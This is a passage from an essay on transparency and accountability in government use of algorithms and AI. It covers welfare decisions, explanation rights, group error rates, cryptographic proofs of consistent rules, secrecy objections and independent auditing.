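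Vredenburgh also wants governments to provide experts free of charge, since an explanation is no help to someone who can't use it. After Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions, people received notices saying they had "failed to cooperate". A state senator complained that they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign.

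The main difficulty is that a rule simple enough to put in a letter may not be the rule that a complex model applies. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified explanation can mislead. When the stakes are high and the system imposes harms or hands out entitlements, she would still prohibit procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply.

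This seems right for most benefits, because legislators wrote the conditions in words and software can check them one at a time. It is harder to apply when no written rule exists, such as when an inspector must choose which 200 of 10,000 businesses to visit. Outcomes are more useful there, but only if someone determines which choices were mistakes.

### When the more accurate system is one nobody can follow

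In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher calls a government an algocracy if algorithms organise the information behind its decisions and so limit how people take part. He worries less about secret data collection than about decisions that no human can understand. A court can order a department to hand over a secret formula, but that won't make the formula understandable. Keeping a human in charge may not help either, because an official who can't follow the software's reasoning is badly placed to overrule it.

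Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If some decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding the better ones, then a government judged only by its results should give those people power. If software is better still, the same reasoning implies that the software should have power. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results, so citizens lose something even if the decisions improve. He doubts they can avoid the loss, because rejecting the software means accepting worse decisions, and he finds no satisfactory way to make its reasoning accessible to citizens.

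Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity does not by itself make a government illegitimate, but does when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations that rulers owe the public. He adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. Even if they don't, a welfare department that uses an algorithm still owes claimants a fair hearing. If it can't give them a hearing because nobody understands the software, it has violated their rights.

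Danaher's dilemma also arises only if the opaque system is more accurate. In the *Loomis* case, a four-factor formula might have done as well as the secret program. A government that wants to use an opaque system should have to compare it publicly with the best simple one. If the gain in accuracy is small, citizens have no reason to give up explanations to get it.

### Reasoned transparency and 5,000 mistakes

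Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They contrast "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders see into the government, with reasoned transparency, which requires the government to give good reasons for its actions. They argue that reasoned transparency largely satisfies American administrative law. An agency can explain what it designed an algorithm to do, what data it used and how it checked the results. It doesn't have to publish the source code or show how the model combines its variables. Courts also usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

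This is a plausible account of how agencies can defend their general policies. It also doesn't require disclosing the billions of numbers that make up a language model, which a claimant couldn't use. But it runs into problems when applied to individual decisions.

Suppose software decides 100,000 benefit claims, states 95% confidence in each decision and is right 95% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated overall and makes 5,000 mistakes. Now suppose that 3,000 of them fall on 10,000 people with irregular work:

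| | Claims | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with irregular work | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

The agency could truthfully tell a court that it had tested the software and found it 95% accurate. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is owed depends partly on the risk of error, but it measured that risk by cases in general rather than by rare exceptions. Whether the relevant error rate here is 5% or 30% therefore depends on whether a court treats 10,000 people as an exception.

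A refused claimant can face a risk of error higher than 30%. Suppose that 9,000 of the people with irregular work are entitled to the benefit, and that all 3,000 mistakes are wrongful refusals. The software also correctly refuses the 1,000 who are not entitled, so 3,000 of its 4,000 refusals in this group are wrong. A refusal letter to someone in the group therefore has a 75% chance of being mistaken, even though it is marked "95% confident".

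She can do very little with that figure. She may think an appeal has a 5% chance of success and give up. The agency could correct the calibration so that people in her group see 70%, but the software would still refuse the same 3,000 people. A list of sources may be no more useful. The letter could cite the right section of the law and her genuine tax record but leave out the step between them, in which the software counted income for weeks when she had none. She could use her payslips to dispute a sentence such as "we counted A$1,000 of earnings in the fortnight from 3 March".

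### One system's mistakes everywhere

Human caseworkers might also make 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims and be hard on people with irregular work. But different caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, so someone who applies again may get a different answer. If the department uses a single system, that person may get the same wrong answer each time.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender may wrong nobody, even if it rests on a silly criterion, because the applicant can go elsewhere. They think arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when many employers or lenders use the same algorithm and shut the same people out of a wide range of opportunities. Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 30% of eligible applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 2.7% of these applicants will be refused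 by all three, compared with 30% if the agencies share one system that makes the same mistakes each time.

Creel and Hellman consider adding some randomness so that the same people don't always lose. That could work for job applications, where many candidates are equally suitable. It is a poor remedy for benefit claims, since a claimant who meets the conditions should get the money every time. A better remedy is an appeal to a person who judges the claim without seeing the software's answer. A second AI system with much the same training data would help less.

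Uniform mistakes can be easier to put right. Once somebody finds the faulty income rule, the department can correct it and reopen all 3,000 claims together. If 3,000 caseworkers had each made one mistake for a different reason, the department would probably never find most of them.

### Six layers of openness

No single disclosure would protect the claimant with irregular work, but several together might. Each has a gap that another can partly fill.

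| What is open | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The aims and rules in force | What the system is supposed to do, and whether that is lawful | Whether the system does it |
| Reasons in each case, with a way to contest them | The fact or rule that a claimant can dispute | Causes that the stated reasons omit, and mistakes nobody appeals |
| Error records by group | Who bears the mistakes | Which decisions were wrong, and any group nobody thought to count |
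| Who can change the system, and a log of changes | Who is answerable when results shift | Whether a change made things better |
| Independent access to test it | Influences that appear in no stated reason | Whatever the testers don't think to vary |
| The power to suspend or replace it | Whether anyone can act on the other five | What is wrong with the system |

The aims have to include how to trade one kind of mistake against another. Many systems calculate a score and refuse a claim if the score falls below a threshold. As Scantamburlo and colleagues explain, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. How many wrongful payments a country should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal is a political question that should not be left to whoever configures the software. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*,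 note that there is no established science of what a society should optimise for. If the system is a language model, its written instructions belong in this layer too, since they can determine whether it follows the letter of the law or its own idea of justice.

People need a way to appeal a decision as well as an explanation of it. Vredenburgh observes that people can't use an explanation of why the state refused them a benefit to overturn the refusal unless there is an appeals process. An appeals process is useless, in turn, to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite findings that American states using algorithms have sometimes not told people that a decision had been made, or how to appeal it. People may also lack the time, money or legal knowledge to take the state to court. The refusal letter should therefore name the deciding fact, the rule and an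 official who can reverse the decision.

Error records can't be based on appeals alone. If only one in ten people appeal when they are wrongly refused, 3,000 mistakes look like 300. A better method is to have experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the software's answers. In a sample of 1,000 claims from the example above, they would expect to find about 50 mistakes, with about 30 among the 100 or so people with irregular work and 20 among the other 900. The difference in error rates would be obvious even in a sample this small, but only if the claims were separated by type of work. Auditors would probably separate them by sex and age first, and might see nothing unusual.

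The log of changes matters because software moves discretion away from the office where people meet their caseworkers. In Lazar's example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. No single official could do that before. Lazar wants an audit trail that leads from each decision to someone with authority to make it, and from there to the public. Without one, contractors can end up changing the law. He argues that this has happened with online copyright. Platforms avoid liability if they promptly block pirated material, so they have built filters that block too much, in effect making the law stricter without authorisation.

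### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A log records the changes a department admits to, but it doesn't prove that the department applied the recorded rule to a particular claim. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose a way to prove that it did without revealing other people's files, or even the rule.

The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before deciding any claims, the department takes its rule $R$ and a long random key $k$ and publishes

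$$c=H(R,k)$$

$H$ is a function chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out $R$ from $c$, or find a different rule that produces the same $c$. The department has now fixed its rule and can't quietly swap it later. For each claimant $i$, it commits to her data $x_i$ in the same way, with a separate key $k_i$:

$$c_i=H(x_i,k_i)$$

It gives her $x_i$ and $k_i$, so that she can check that the envelope contains her correct details. Along with the decision $y_i$, it then issues a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true, while revealing nothing else. Here the statement is that the rule inside $c$, applied to the data inside $c_i$, gives $y_i$:

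$$R(x_i)=y_i$$

Because every proof refers to the same $c$, outsiders know that the government applied the same rule to every claimant. If the government has published the rule, as it should for benefits, the proofs need to conceal only the claimants' data. If the rule is secret, a court or auditor can still open the commitment and read it.

The method can cover lotteries too. New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) reports that officials do not disclose this process to parents. The city could commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a public draw it doesn't control. Parents could then verify that nobody had picked the lottery numbers to favour particular children.

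The proof establishes only consistency. Robodebt would have passed, because it applied the same bad averaging rule to everyone. The proof also can't show that a claimant's data are true, which is why she has to see them. For large models, proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 claims would take one such set-up almost three years. A department could reduce that time by making all the commitments in advance and producing proofs only for a random sample that an auditor chooses afterwards.

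### Gaming, secrecy and security

Governments often object that people will exploit whatever they learn. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure seriously increases this risk only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is supposed to measure.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
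4. The change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

A fraud detector that looks for homes with low water use meets all four conditions. A system that uses age does not, because people can't change their age. The Robodebt rule fails the fourth, because a claimant who learned about averaging and sent in her payslips would be correcting an error, which the department should want.

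When the risk is real, the government can still explain the system to someone other than the people it might catch. Lazar argues that an army shouldn't explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but should explain them to elected representatives in a secure setting, because it acts in its citizens' name. The same arrangement would work for a fraud detector.

Companies' trade secrets deserve some protection too, but the case for protecting them is often weak when the customer is a government. The usual argument is that a company won't invest in a product that rivals can copy for free. But if a government orders a custom system, the price already covers the cost of inventing it, as Cofone and Strandburg point out. The argument is stronger when the government buys a product that the company also sells to others, though even then the company can let an auditor examine it in confidence.

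Another reason to be sceptical of secrecy is that the people who ask for it often benefit from it. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but knows more and has partly different interests. Here the agent is the department or its contractor, and the principal is the public. The agent can save money by building a mediocre system, because outsiders can't easily see how much better it could have been. It may also work hardest to prevent the mistakes that get noticed, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a crime. Nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released.

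Cofone and Strandburg propose using error records to decide when to examine a system more closely. Publishing how often a system errs, and against whom, doesn't help people game it or competitors copy it. If the errors fall mostly on one group or in one direction, the law should presume that the department has to disclose more, and leave it to the department to argue otherwise. In the benefits example, the gap between 30% and 2.2% would trigger that presumption.

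This is the most practical proposal for getting past a claim of secrecy, because people can ask questions about the software without understanding it. But the department would have a strong incentive to keep its recorded error rate low, for instance by counting a refusal as a mistake only if a court reversed it, so someone else has to count the errors. That person is also an agent of the public, and may be lazy or too friendly with the department. Cofone and Strandburg set this aside as a separate problem.

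### Reasons that outsiders can follow

C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) raises a deeper objection. Experts often rely on judgement they can't fully explain to people without their training. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons the public will accept, as Onora O'Neill also feared. Nguyen adds that they may stop using their expertise and act only on grounds that outsiders can follow. An experienced child protection worker might sense that something is wrong in a household but take no action because she found nothing she could write in a report. Nguyen still thinks transparency is a useful protection against corrupt and biased experts, but one that also keeps good experts from using some of their skill.

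Software can raise a similar problem. A model might detect neglect more accurately from 400 weak signals than from the five that fit in a letter. If the law requires the letter to state the real grounds, the agency may have to use the five-signal version and miss some neglected children.

Some of the drawbacks are avoidable. Lazar argues that institutions can explain their decisions without access to anyone's private thoughts. They can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. The child protection worker could record that the house worried her, that a colleague who visited separately had the same concern, and that 60% of her past concerns of this kind proved justified. Outsiders could assess those facts without sharing her intuition. An agency could do the same for a 400-signal model if it used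 the model only to decide whom to visit and required evidence that the family could dispute before acting against them.

Requiring decisions to rest on reasons that people can contest will rule out some correct decisions, and a government that adopts this requirement should admit it. The requirement is still worthwhile for a decision to remove a child or stop a payment, because a family can't contest a social worker's hunch or an unexplained score based on 400 variables.

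### What outside evaluators can see in late 2026

Most independent access to leading AI models still depends on their developers' consent. METR saw raw chains of thought on terms agreed with the developers, and all three developers in Davies and Bearman's audit gave outsiders only partial access. An evaluator embedded in a developer could in principle see more, such as failed tests and changes made during training. But her independence is limited if the developer can end the arrangement or decide what she publishes.

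These evaluators mainly study the model, which is only one part of a system that governs. A welfare department adds its own instructions and connects the model to its databases, and its staff decide how closely to check the results. An evaluator could know everything about GPT-6 Astra and still not know that a department had told it to average people's incomes. Past accuracy may not carry over to the department, as Scantamburlo and colleagues warn. If the tests contained few people with irregular work, or parliament has since changed the rules, the department can learn little from the reported 95%.

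Public auditors can examine the whole system better because they can have a legal right to a department's records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that six did not meet all its basic requirements. An auditor of an AI official would need the same right to records. She would also need a working copy of the system with its current instructions, so that she could submit invented claims and change one detail at a time. She should choose the tests and publish the results without needing the department's permission.

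None of this will help much if the department can't turn the system off. Suppose the system handles 100,000 claims a year and a caseworker can decide ten a day. Replacing it would take 10,000 working days a year, or about 45 full-time caseworkers. If the department has dismissed its caseworkers, the minister can either keep a system she knows is wrongly refusing people or stop deciding claims. She would need to have enough trained staff, or a simpler system that works, already in place when the auditor's report arrives.
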